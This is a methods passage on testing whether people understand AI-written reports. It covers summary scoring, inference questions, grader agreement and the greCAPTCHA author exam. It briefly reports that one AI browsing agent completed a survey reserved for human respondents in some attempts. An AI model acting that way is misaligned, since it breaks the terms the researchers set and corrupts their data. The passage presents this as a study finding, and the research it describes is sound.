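Reviews disagree about how much teach-back helps. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a meta-analysis of adult patients and care partners that found no consistent effect on knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge and understanding among the most consistent improvements. Both findings are about whether teach-back improves understanding, not how accurately it detects misunderstanding. A researcher who uses it as a measure should score only the reader's first explanation, because later explanations also reflect the corrections the reader has received.

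Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but hard to write. AI models can write them in bulk, but *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) warns that such questions may test lower levels of understanding than the researcher asked for. A question can also have two defensible answers. *STARC* (2020) describes a check in which three people see each question with its passage and say whether it has one correct answer, several or none.

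Asking readers to predict a new case tests whether they can use what they read. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) combined prediction with simpler questions. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Six tested recall, for example by asking which of two equivalent snippets was in the code. The rest asked what a snippet was for, or how the website would change if the snippet changed.

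Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They did worse on three of the four types of question, all except "what would change". A researcher who had asked only that type might have found no gap. Asking only about recall would partly have measured which students had typed the code.

The students also had to extend the game, for instance by letting a player win by taking all four corners. Agent users did slightly better at this, but they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the original game worked, agent users did worse. Scores on a practical task can therefore reflect the starting point as well as understanding, so everyone should start from the same one.

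### When a good summary hides a misunderstanding

The main objection to summaries is that people can rephrase sentences without grasping them. Suppose the manager writes:

> The script matched every test invoice. Bills in other currencies go through without a match. The agent recommends starting everywhere on Monday.

Every statement in the manager's answer agrees with the report, so a scorer would have to give it full marks. But the manager could write this and still believe that the foreign bills had passed, because "go through" is as ambiguous as "pass through".

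The usual reply is to add questions that require inference. One such question is, "A supplier in Zurich bills 9,000 francs for an order worth 6,000. Will the script catch this, and how do you know?" The manager would probably say yes, because the script is meant to catch overcharges. Someone who had understood the report would say no, because the script never compares that bill with anything. Asking for the reason makes a lucky guess much less likely to earn credit.

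A reader may understand every claim in a report and still get an inference question wrong, because they reason badly or lack a fact needed to answer it. The answer should therefore follow from the output and facts that every participant knows. It also helps to score inference questions separately from questions about what the text states, because a change to a text can raise one score and lower the other, as it did for the knowledgeable students in McNamara and colleagues' study.

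Research on reading in schools gives another reason to use more than one task. Scammacca (2018), in *Interpreting Reading Comprehension Test Results*, notes that different comprehension tests correlate less strongly than we would expect if they measured the same thing. Diggs cautions against treating retelling and summary tests as interchangeable with other measures.

### greCAPTCHA

Conferences and journals now receive papers whose authors may not understand them, because an AI model did much of the writing. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam for these authors. It measures what the paper calls the capacity to verify, which is the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess a paper's claims, methods and evidence critically. This is broader than comprehension as used here, but the exam is a useful example because it tests understanding of one specific document.

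A researcher submits a paper and a statement of what they contributed to it. The model GPT-5.6 Sol uses both to write eight questions, two of each kind, along with a grading rubric:

- Planted-error questions are multiple choice and ask which version of a detail the paper reports. The detail must appear only once in the paper. The wrong options change a number or a name, because changing "improves" to "degrades" would be too easy to spot.
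- Unstated-rationale questions ask why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't explain.
- Background-knowledge questions ask for an explanation of a concept that the paper relies on but doesn't define. The definition earns up to 70 points, and saying why the concept matters to the paper earns up to 30.
- Failure-mode questions ask for a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down, and why. Stock answers, such as that the sample is small, earn nothing.

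An automated grader then compares the answers with the rubrics.

Payan and colleagues gave the exam to 31 researchers, most of them PhD students. Each person answered questions on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes per paper and the paper open in front of them. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

Payan and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated authors from non-authors. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. greCAPTCHA reached 0.90, so the author had the higher score in about 865 of the 961 possible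 pairs. Even at the best cut-off, though, the exam would wrongly flag about one author in five.

The multiple-choice questions contributed almost nothing. Their AUC was 0.595, and leaving them out raised the overall AUC to 0.934. People answered 85% of them correctly on their own papers and 71% on unfamiliar ones, but the difference was no longer significant once Payan and colleagues excluded unanswered questions. Several participants pointed out that they could search the paper for the words in the question, so questions about stated details mostly test people's ability to search when they can see the text.

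The AUC of 0.90 probably overstates how well such an exam would separate good readers from poor ones. Participants received the unfamiliar paper the day before, but nine of the 31 reported spending no time on it, and another 14 spent ten minutes or less. The exam therefore mostly compared people who had written a paper with people who had barely read one. A comprehension test has to make a finer distinction, between people who have all read the same output. The gap in scores can be small even after a brief reading. One participant spent five minutes on an unfamiliar paper close to their own research area and scored 50.6 on it, compared with 53.1 on their own paper.

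The scores also mean little on their own. Authors averaged only half marks on their own work, apparently in large part because the grading was strict. Of the 31 participants, 23 said they were unsure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of the grading. One of them protested, "I made this up myself, I made this myself!" after their account of their own invention was marked wrong under the rubric. Stating the intended audience in the instructions would remove some of the uncertainty about detail.

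Some of the questions don't suit AI outputs. It would be unfair to ask the manager why the agent chose one matching method over another if the report doesn't include the reason. Failure-mode questions transfer well if the answer follows from the text. For example, "Describe an overcharge that this script would miss" would work for the invoice report. It would also be sensible to copy the rule that stock answers get no credit.

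### Who should read

The readers should resemble the people who will use the output. For the invoice report, that means managers who approve payments, and perhaps programmers who will maintain the script. The two groups might misread different parts of the report, so a single average would describe neither group. The readers should not have worked on the task, since someone who already knows what the script does could answer the questions correctly without reading the report.

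The evidence on how much expertise matters is mixed. Payan and colleagues gave about half of their participants an unfamiliar paper from their own field and the rest a paper from another field. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, which Payan and colleagues take as a sign that the exam measures more than general knowledge of a field. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and those reading in their own field tended to score higher on background knowledge. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, background knowledge strongly predicted comprehension, whichever AI tool the students used.

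Balepur and colleagues could see this because every student first took a 12-question quiz on web programming. A quiz like this lets a researcher compare readers who know equally much about the subject. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues studied people's ratings of AI text and screened participants with a 25-question English test. Without such a test, a researcher could mistake trouble with English for trouble with the output.

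### Time, pay and follow-up questions

Twenty of the greCAPTCHA participants mentioned time pressure. Three ran out of time on their own papers and averaged 10.4 points, which reflected the time limit more than their understanding. To avoid this, a researcher can set a generous limit after a trial run and record how long each person takes. A tight limit is realistic if the question is how well busy supervisors understand reports, but it should apply only to the reading, because people also need time to write down what they understood.

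Paying a bonus for accurate answers gives people a reason to read carefully, just as being responsible for real payments would. Payan and colleagues paid everyone $30 for taking part, and Balepur and colleagues' students received course credit. Flat rewards like these don't discourage skimming. But a bonus also rewards cheating, so it is safest in a supervised session.

If readers can ask the model follow-up questions, their scores depend on how well they ask and how well the model replies, as well as on the original output, and every reader ends up with a slightly different text. Real users can ask questions, though, so it's informative to test both with and without them. It's better to use a separate group for each version, because writing a summary before asking questions may alert people to gaps they would not otherwise have noticed.

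### Participants who use AI

If a participant pastes the output into a chatbot and asks for a summary, their answer doesn't show whether they understood the output. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for this kind of behavior among 250 people who took an online survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who copied a long passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants recruited on Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

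Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they flagged nobody for AI use, compared with four people without the request, but with 50 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI despite being asked not to. Disabling copy and paste worked poorly on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of those participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

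Comprehension tests are harder to protect than opinion surveys. Xu and Malkin did not count people who used AI only to understand the questions, which was reasonable for their purpose, but in a comprehension test that would be the most damaging kind of cheating. Someone could photograph the report with a phone, read a chatbot's explanation and type a summary in their own words without pasting anything. The style of the answers is also a weak clue, although in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned AI-like writing more often than any other sign.

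AI agents that operate a web browser can now complete a whole survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three of them a version of a survey that asked for human answers only. Claude and Gemini refused every time, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts. These agents are already several generations old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that some agents will complete a survey meant only for humans.

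The most reliable way to keep participants from using AI is to have them read in a supervised room on the researcher's computer, as Popp and colleagues did. This costs more per person and limits who can take part. For online studies, Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking again at the end whether they did, and recording copy and paste events. If the intended readers would normally ask an AI model to explain the output, a separate group should do so.

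### Two essential controls

A comprehension score is hard to interpret without a no-text baseline, which is the score people get without seeing the text. Agents' reports are fairly predictable. Anyone told that an agent had written a script to match invoices might guess that the script worked and that the agent recommends using it. If people who never saw the report can state half of its key points, a reader who states 60% has learned little from it.

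Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, turned this idea into a measure of how good a question is. Six native German speakers judged whether each answer option was correct, first by guessing and then with the text. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives what they call text informativity:

$$\text{text informativity} = \text{answerability} - \text{guessability}$$

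Seeing the text raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on questions written by people, 26 points on questions by GPT-4 and 19 points on questions by Llama 2. Both models are now old. The easiest questions to guess were about events in the news, because people could answer them from general knowledge. Questions about what the text itself said were harder to guess, and the models wrote fewer of them.

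Säuberli and Clematide had the same people guess the answers before reading the text. That works for checking questions, but in a test of an output, people who had already seen the questions would know what to look for when they read. The group that answers without the output should therefore be different people with similar backgrounds. They should know what a real user would know before reading the output, including the task the user gave the model. Balepur and colleagues ran a simpler check: two students answered 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right when chance was 50%, so the wording of the options was not revealing the answers.

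The other control is a human-written text with the same content. If managers misunderstand a model's report on a two-day engineering task, the task itself may be hard to explain. A person's report on the same work shows how much better the explanation could have been.

In an invented example, the no-text group scores 40%, readers of the model's report score 55%, and readers of the human version score 80%. Reading the model's report added 15 points and reading the human version added 40, so the content can't be the whole problem. If readers of both versions had scored 55%, the content or the questions would be the more likely cause of the low scores.

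This only works if the two versions have the same content. The writer should get the finished script, the test results and a list of the key points, but not the model's report, which might influence the wording. Someone else should then check that both versions make the same claims. Several writers are better than one, because a single writer may be unusually clear or dull. Readers should not know which version a model wrote.

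Neither greCAPTCHA nor the study by Balepur and colleagues has this control. Payan and colleagues compared two papers with different content, though they tried to match them on length, mathematical density and number of results, since a harder unfamiliar paper would have lowered scores by itself. Balepur and colleagues compared code that an agent had written with code that students had mostly written themselves, and people learn a lot about code by writing it. Their result shows that students understood less when they delegated the writing, but not that the agent's code was harder to read than another person's code would have been.

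### A one-page protocol

This protocol tests how well one group of readers understands a set of AI outputs.

1. Decide who the readers are and what they need the outputs for, such as finance managers deciding whether to approve a script.
2. List the key points of each output. Write three or four new-case questions whose answers follow from the output and from things that every reader knows.
3. Ask three people who know the subject to answer the questions with the output in view. Drop any question on which they disagree. Fix the scoring rules and the pass mark before collecting any data.
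4. Commission human-written versions with the same key points and similar length.
5. Recruit readers who have not worked on the tasks. Give them a short quiz on the background knowledge and, if necessary, a language test.
6. Assign each reader at random to the model's version, the human version or no text. Nobody should see two versions of the same output.
7. Run the session under supervision, without phones or AI tools. Explain that the text is on trial, not the reader, and offer a bonus for accuracy.
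8. Show the output along with everything a real user would have seen before it. Set a generous time limit based on a trial run, and record the time each reader takes.
9. With the text still in view, ask: "A colleague has to act on this and can't see it. Tell them in your own words what it says." Collect the summary before showing any questions, since the questions could reveal what matters.
10. Ask the new-case questions, again with the text in view, and require a reason for each answer.
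11. Give the no-text group only the task that the user gave the model. Ask them to guess what the output says, then have them answer the same questions.
12. If real users would ask follow-up questions, let a separate group put them to the model, and save the conversations.
13. Report the summary scores and the new-case scores separately for each version and each level of background knowledge, next to the no-text baseline.

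## Scoring a summary against what the model said

Once readers have written their summaries, graders decide how well each one matches the model's output. They could quickly give each summary a single mark out of ten, but two graders could give the same summary a 6 for different reasons. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) says that graders produce more repeatable results when they break the content into small units and look for each one.

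### Listing the key points

Suppose the invoice agent had written a fuller report:

> I tested the script on 400 invoices from March. It matched all of them to their purchase orders and flagged 14 that charged more than the order, by €9,200 in total. The script emails each flagged invoice to the office that placed the order, which can approve or reject it. If a supplier has delivered only part of an order, the script holds the invoice until the rest arrives. Foreign-currency invoices pass through unmatched because the script has no exchange rates. A full run takes two minutes. I recommend switching the script on at all offices on Monday. Anyone in finance can switch it off.

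A researcher starts by splitting the report into separate claims. The recommendation contains two claims, because a reader could know that the agent recommends turning on the script at every office but be wrong about the day.

Deciding exactly how small a claim should be is hard, and Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for leaving this to each person's judgment. They had people write short questions and answers about each verb, such as "What did the script flag?" and "14 invoices". This gave an average of 17 units per news summary, compared with 11 for the same summaries under an earlier method. The smaller units also allow partial credit. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the question-and-answer pairs for a verb.

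Very small units make each error count for less in a comprehension test. If the researcher split the invoice report into 40 units, the manager might lose only one point in 40 for misreading the sentence about foreign currency. Claims roughly as long as a clause are easier to grade and give each error more weight.

The researcher also has to decide which claims are key points that a complete summary should contain. People who understand a text equally well still choose different things to include, so several experts should summarize the report for the same purpose and at the same length as the readers. The experts should then meet to agree on what each claim means. If they can't agree whether "pass through unmatched" means that the script skips those invoices, the sentence is ambiguous, and the researcher should report that instead of marking readers down for it.

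### The pyramid method

In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced a way to turn several people's summaries into a weighted list of claims. They wanted to evaluate computer-written summaries, but the method works for any summary. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) illustrates it with six human summaries of an industrial espionage case. All six mention that an executive named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that claim has a weight of 6. Only three give the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. Sorting the claims by weight produces a pyramid, with a few claims that everyone included at the top and many that only one person included at the bottom.

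In the invoice example, five experts write summaries, and the researcher keeps every claim that at least three of them include. This leaves 12 key points. The two dropped claims, that the invoices came from March and that a run takes two minutes, each have a weight of 1.

The manager then summarizes the report:

> The agent tried the script on 400 invoices, and it matched them all to purchase orders. It caught 14 overcharges worth €9,200, and it emails those to the office that placed the order. Foreign-currency invoices passed too. Head office has already approved the script. The agent proposes turning it on everywhere, starting Monday.

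| Key point | Weight | Manager's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tested the script on 400 invoices | 4 | Correct |
| The script matched all of them to purchase orders | 5 | Correct |
| It flagged 14 that charged more than the order | 5 | Correct |
| The overcharges come to €9,200 | 4 | Correct |
| The script emails each overcharge to the office that placed the order | 4 | Correct |
| That office can approve or reject the invoice | 3 | Missing |
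| The script holds invoices for partly delivered orders | 3 | Missing |
| It does not compare foreign-currency invoices with purchase orders | 4 | Distorted |
| The reason is that it has no exchange rates | 3 | Missing |
| The agent recommends switching the script on at all offices | 5 | Correct |
| The agent recommends doing so on Monday | 5 | Correct |
| Anyone in finance can switch it off again | 3 | Missing |

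The original pyramid score compares a summary with the best one that someone could write using the same number of claims:

$$P = \frac{\text{total weight of the claims in the summary}}{\text{greatest total weight possible with that many claims}}$$

The manager makes nine statements. The seven correct ones have a total weight of 32, and the other two score nothing. The nine heaviest claims in the pyramid add up to 39, so the manager scores 32/39, or 0.82. A second version divides by the total weight of the ten heaviest claims, because the experts' summaries average ten claims, and gives 32/42, or 0.76. Nenkova and colleagues found that the second version distinguished better between systems and was less sensitive to graders' mistakes.

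Both scores look good, even though the person who got them is about to let foreign bills through unchecked. The method measures how well people choose content, and it weights each claim by how often experts mention it, not by how much harm a mistake about it would do. The overcharge total and the foreign-currency limitation both have a weight of 4, although being wrong about the total would probably change nothing on Monday. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision of the method that leaves the weights out.

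Nenkova and colleagues also tested how many experts the method needs. They scored summaries against references built from one to eight human summaries, then checked the results against references built from nine. With one human summary as the reference, the same summary could score from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference. When one summary was truly better than another, a reference built from one human summary reversed their order 8% of the time, while a reference built from four almost never did. The overall chance of a wrong comparison, which includes missing a real difference and finding one that doesn't exist, fell from 35% with one human summary to 14% with four and 10% with five.

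They recommend using summaries from four or five writers. Each of their summaries condensed about ten news articles into 100 words, so the writers had a lot to choose from. Experts summarizing one short report would probably agree more, so three might be enough. A researcher can check this by adding another expert's summary and seeing whether the list of key points still changes.

### Marking each statement

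The grader now matches each statement in the reader's summary to the key point it addresses, if any. A statement is correct if it means the same as the output, even if the wording differs. It is distorted if it concerns something in the output but changes the meaning, as "foreign-currency invoices passed too" does. It is invented if nothing in the output supports it, as with the claim that head office has signed off. A key point is missing if no statement addresses it.

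Many scoring methods don't distinguish distorted points from missing ones. Zhang and colleagues' graders, for instance, recorded only whether each unit was present. The difference matters in a test of understanding. A manager who doesn't mention the foreign-currency invoices may have been saving space, and might look them up before Monday, but one who writes that those invoices passed has a false belief and no reason to check it.

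Some statements are harder to classify, so the grader needs rules for them in advance:

- A true statement about a minor claim, such as "a run takes two minutes", is correct but doesn't match a key point. It raises precision and leaves coverage unchanged.
- A conclusion that follows from the output, such as "the script could miss an overcharge in francs", is also correct.
- Something the reader knows from elsewhere, such as "most of our foreign suppliers are Swiss", counts as invented even if it is true, because the output doesn't say it.
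- A vague statement, such as "it caught some overcharges", is correct only if the experts decided that the number isn't essential.

Zhang and colleagues told their graders to accept a unit if the summary stated it, implied it or allowed someone to infer it. This rule is lenient toward ambiguous wording such as "go through without a match", so the protocol also includes questions about new cases.

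### Coverage, precision and F1

Three numbers summarize the marks:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{key points stated correctly}}{\text{all key points}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

The manager stated 7 of the 12 key points correctly, so coverage is 7/12, or 0.58. Seven of the manager's nine statements were correct, so precision is 7/9, or 0.78. F1, which combines the two, is 0.67.

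F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If someone writes only "it matched all of the invoices", their summary has a precision of 1 but a coverage of 0.08. Its F1 is 0.15, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.54, which is far too high for a summary that leaves out so much.

The formulas resemble the unweighted recall and precision that Nenkova and colleagues define, except that here a true statement about a claim outside the pyramid doesn't lower precision, because the reader has understood that claim correctly.

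Someone could get full marks on all three measures by copying out the whole report. Zhang and colleagues point out this problem with their own measure, so they reduce the scores of long summaries. In a test with human readers, it's simpler to set a word limit and ask for the reader's own words. The limit should leave enough room for the key points, since otherwise coverage would partly measure how concisely people can write.

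### Where averages mislead, and the pass mark

Suppose two of the manager's colleagues, the accountant and the buyer, also summarize the report. The accountant misreads the foreign-currency limitation in the same way as the manager but states everything else correctly. The buyer writes a shorter summary that leaves out three minor points but gets both the recommendation and the limitation right.

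| Reader | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Foreign-currency limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.67 | Distorted |
| Accountant | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Distorted |
| Buyer | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | Correct |

The accountant has the highest F1 but would approve the script without arranging any check on foreign bills, which the buyer would know to arrange. Averages give the 12 key points equal weight, but the decision on Monday depends mostly on two of them. Other fields have the same problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that leaving one figure out of a summary of a company's earnings call or official filing can change how people interpret the rest.

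A reader has therefore understood an output if the summary states the conclusion and the main qualification correctly and coverage is at least 70%. The main qualification is the condition or limitation that would most change what the reader does. Coverage counts every key point equally, so with 12 key points a summary must cover at least nine. The manager fails because the summary distorts the qualification and coverage is 58%. The accountant fails only on the qualification, and the buyer passes.

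The experts choose the conclusion and the main qualification before anyone grades a summary. Some outputs have no important qualification, so only the conclusion and the 70% requirement apply to them. If an output has two equally serious qualifications, the safest rule is to require both.

The 70% pass mark is a convention. No experiment has shown that people who state 70% of the key points make good decisions and people who state 65% do not. Researchers should also report how many people would pass at 60% and 80%. If the main finding depends on the threshold, it isn't secure. The pass mark also has no minimum for precision, so someone could pass despite inventing several claims. Reporting precision alongside the pass rate makes this visible.

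The experts' own summaries are worth checking against the pass mark. The limitation on foreign currency has a weight of 4 because one of the five experts left it out. That expert fails, although probably not because they misunderstood anything. At most 80% of the experts pass, so it would be unfair to expect every other reader to pass. If many experts fail, the instructions may not explain clearly enough what the summary is for. Telling everyone that a colleague will use the summary to decide whether to approve the script would make them more likely to mention the limitation.

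An average coverage of 90% across 20 readers doesn't show whether they missed different minor points or all misread the same sentence. Nenkova and colleagues suggest recording a separate result for every claim, which lets researchers compare two summaries claim by claim and gives them much more data. In a comprehension test, these results show which sentence in the output caused the trouble. However, someone who skims will tend to miss several points at once, so 12 results from one reader are less informative than 12 independent results.

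### Measuring agreement between graders

Different graders may mark the same summary differently, so at least two people should grade a good share of the summaries without seeing each other's marks. Percent agreement alone is a poor measure of how reliable their grading is. If nearly all the key points are correct, two careless graders who mark nearly everything as correct will agree on almost every mark.

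Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two graders:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each grader assigned marks at random in the same overall proportions. Suppose two graders judge 100 key points, each marks 80 as correct, and they agree on 88. By chance they would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

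Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

In this example, alpha has almost the same value as kappa, but it is more flexible because it also works with three or more graders and can treat some disagreements as less serious than others. If one grader found a claim twice in a summary and another found it three times, Nenkova and colleagues counted this as a disagreement of 0.2 instead of 1. A researcher could similarly count "distorted" against "missing" as half a disagreement, since neither mark gives the reader credit, and "distorted" against "correct" as a full one.

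Training and clear rules seem to help graders agree. Nenkova and colleagues found alphas of 0.49 to 0.68 across six pairs when untrained graders worked under time pressure. Zhang and colleagues accepted only graders who scored above 90% on a practice task. They had three people make each judgment, used the majority's answer, and reached an average alpha of 0.74. They list values of 0.66 to 0.75 for three earlier studies with similar methods. The studies used different texts and units, so training may not explain the whole difference.

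The untrained graders' total scores were more consistent than their individual marks. The correlation between two graders' totals ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across the pairs. Two graders can credit a summary with different claims and still reach the same total. The totals are therefore good enough for ranking summaries, but not for deciding who passes, because the pass mark depends on particular claims. If two graders disagree about whether the manager understood the foreign-currency limitation, they will disagree about whether the manager passes, however close their totals are. Agreement on the conclusion and the main qualification should therefore be calculated separately, and a third person should settle every disagreement about them.

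### Can an AI model do the grading?

Grading by hand is slow. If 20 people each read 60 reports with 12 key points each, graders must make 14,400 judgments, not counting repeats. An AI model can grade quickly, but the evidence suggests it works better for some judgments than others.

Zhang and colleagues tried several automatic ways to decide whether a summary contained a given unit. A general-purpose language model given a few examples did best. When people wrote the units and the judgments were automatic, the resulting scores followed human scores more closely than other widely used automatic measures did. This is encouraging, especially since models have improved a lot since 2024. However, the comparison used total scores, which can be right even when individual judgments are wrong.

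AI graders already measure something close to precision. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a model to split 41,331 AI-written news summaries into sentences and compare each sentence with the original article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The grader could not verify most of the rest from the article. A summary that left out the most important news could still score 100%, because the grader checked only what the summary contained.

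Omissions are harder to detect because there is no sentence to check. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) created 80 pairs of summaries in which one version contained a particular fact and the other did not. In 24 of the pairs, the fact was a qualification. They measured how well automatic methods separated the complete summaries from the incomplete ones, using the AUC (where 0.5 is chance). The best existing method they tried reached 0.640. When they asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether each summary omitted something, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score, the AUC was 0.552.

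The results show that a grader's success at spotting false statements is no evidence that it can spot missing ones, so a researcher has to test both. They don't show that a leading model would miss the manager's omissions, because the models tested were small and well behind the best ones available now, and some of the methods were simplified versions of the originals.

Karkehabadi and colleagues instead change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less probable the same summary becomes according to a language model. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't. Averaged over several such changes, this raised the AUC to between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. But the score also shifted when they reworded the source without changing its meaning. Adjusting for this lowered the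 AUC of the single-change version from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in a comprehension test, where people are asked to use their own words.

A sensible compromise is for people to grade the conclusion and the main qualification in every summary, which in the example means 2,400 judgments, and for an AI model to grade the other ten key points. People also grade a random sample of the model's share. The researcher should report the model's agreement with them separately for correct, distorted and missing points, since high overall agreement could hide poor agreement on missing points. The researcher should also check whether the model gives more credit to summaries that repeat the output's phrases, because that would favor copying over understanding.

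The sample can also reveal problems with the key points. Participants in Payan and colleagues' greCAPTCHA study said that an automated grader should accept different answers that are equally correct. If several careful readers give the same "wrong" account of a sentence, the experts should reread that sentence before marking those readers down.

### AI-written answer keys

An AI model can also write the key points, or a reference summary to compare readers' summaries with. This is riskier than using a model as a grader, because a mistake in either affects every reader's score.

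*V-DEAL* (2026), a study of safety in AI models that interpret video, used this approach to test models. A stronger video model wrote a reference summary of each video, and an AI judge rated the tested models' summaries for correctness, detail and overall similarity to the reference. The correctness rating also took the video into account, but a tested model could still lose points for similarity if its summary included a correct detail that the reference lacked.

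*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives examples of video models that overlooked obvious hazards on the road, described vehicles or objects that weren't there, and reported collisions as near misses. The failures occurred in models of different sizes, including some trained on driving data. If a description that called a collision a near miss served as the answer key, people who made the same mistake would score higher than people who correctly reported the collision. These examples don't show how often models make such mistakes, and a model may well make fewer when it reads a short report than when it watches a video, but a similar mistake in the answer key would affect the scores in the same way.

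An omission from the key is harder to notice than an error in it, because readers lose no points for missing what the key leaves out. If the key for the invoice report had left out the limitation on foreign currency, the accountant would have passed with 100% coverage.

Experts who review an AI-written key may defer to it. In Payan and colleagues' study, some of the participating researchers began to doubt their own expertise when the system disagreed with them. Experts should therefore write their own summaries before they see any AI suggestions. A model can then propose claims that all of them overlooked, and the experts can check each one against the output.

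## Why readers' own ratings cannot replace a test

Asking readers how clear an output was, or how well they think they understood it, takes much less work than listing key points and grading summaries, but it can miss a misunderstanding. The manager who approved the invoice script would have rated the agent's report highly, because it was short, its words were familiar, and nothing in it seemed puzzling.

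### How well people judge their own understanding

*Self-regulated learning* (Hoffmann, 2021) describes the familiar experience of thinking you have understood a text, then not knowing what to say when you try to explain it to someone else. To study this, psychologists have people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. They then correlate each person's predictions with their scores. A correlation of 1 means that the person's confidence rises and falls exactly in line with their understanding, while 0 means that their confidence gives no clue to which texts they understood best.

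Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.26) between readers' ratings of their understanding and their test scores. At that correlation, if a reader feels surer about one of two texts, it is the one they understood better about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* gives similar typical averages of 0.25 to 0.27, and *Metacomprehension*, a 2007 review, called people's accuracy "quite poor".

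The figure may not carry over exactly to AI outputs. Most of the research concerns learners who answer from memory, while the manager can reopen the report at any time. Prinz and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with the readers' education, the texts, the timing of the predictions and the type of question.

### Why easy reading feels like understanding

People can't observe their own comprehension directly, so they infer it from clues such as how familiar the topic is, how many details they remember and how much effort the reading took. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people who feel they are working harder tend to judge that they have learned less, although felt effort is related only indirectly to what they learn. An earlier meta-analysis it cites put the correlation between effort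 and judged learning at −0.35.

Effort is a clue to understanding, since someone who repeatedly loses track of the argument in a proof probably hasn't understood it. But effort mostly reveals the trouble that a reader notices, and people can misread a sentence without noticing any. The manager might have stopped to reread a phrase like "calendar it", but didn't reread "pass through" because it immediately suggested a meaning that fitted the rest of the report. The resulting interpretation was coherent but wrong, and a wrong interpretation can feel just as clear as a right one. *How sure am I?* points out that readers who don't realize they have misunderstood a passage are less likely to reread it.

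Fluent wording can therefore keep readers from noticing that they have misunderstood. If someone polished every sentence of the invoice report but never stated that the foreign-currency limitation undermines the recommendation, readers would probably feel more confident and still miss the connection.

People judge their own understanding more accurately under some conditions, for example if they first write a summary of each text some time after reading it, but writing that summary is much like taking a test.

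### AI-written medical summaries

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' ratings of AI-written text with their test scores. The researchers chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using a different prompt for each one. One prompt set no goal, four each asked for a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four. The 150 readers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had no medical training and did not know who had written the summaries.

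While looking at a summary of a study, readers answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the original abstract and rated the summary's informativeness, faithfulness and background information.

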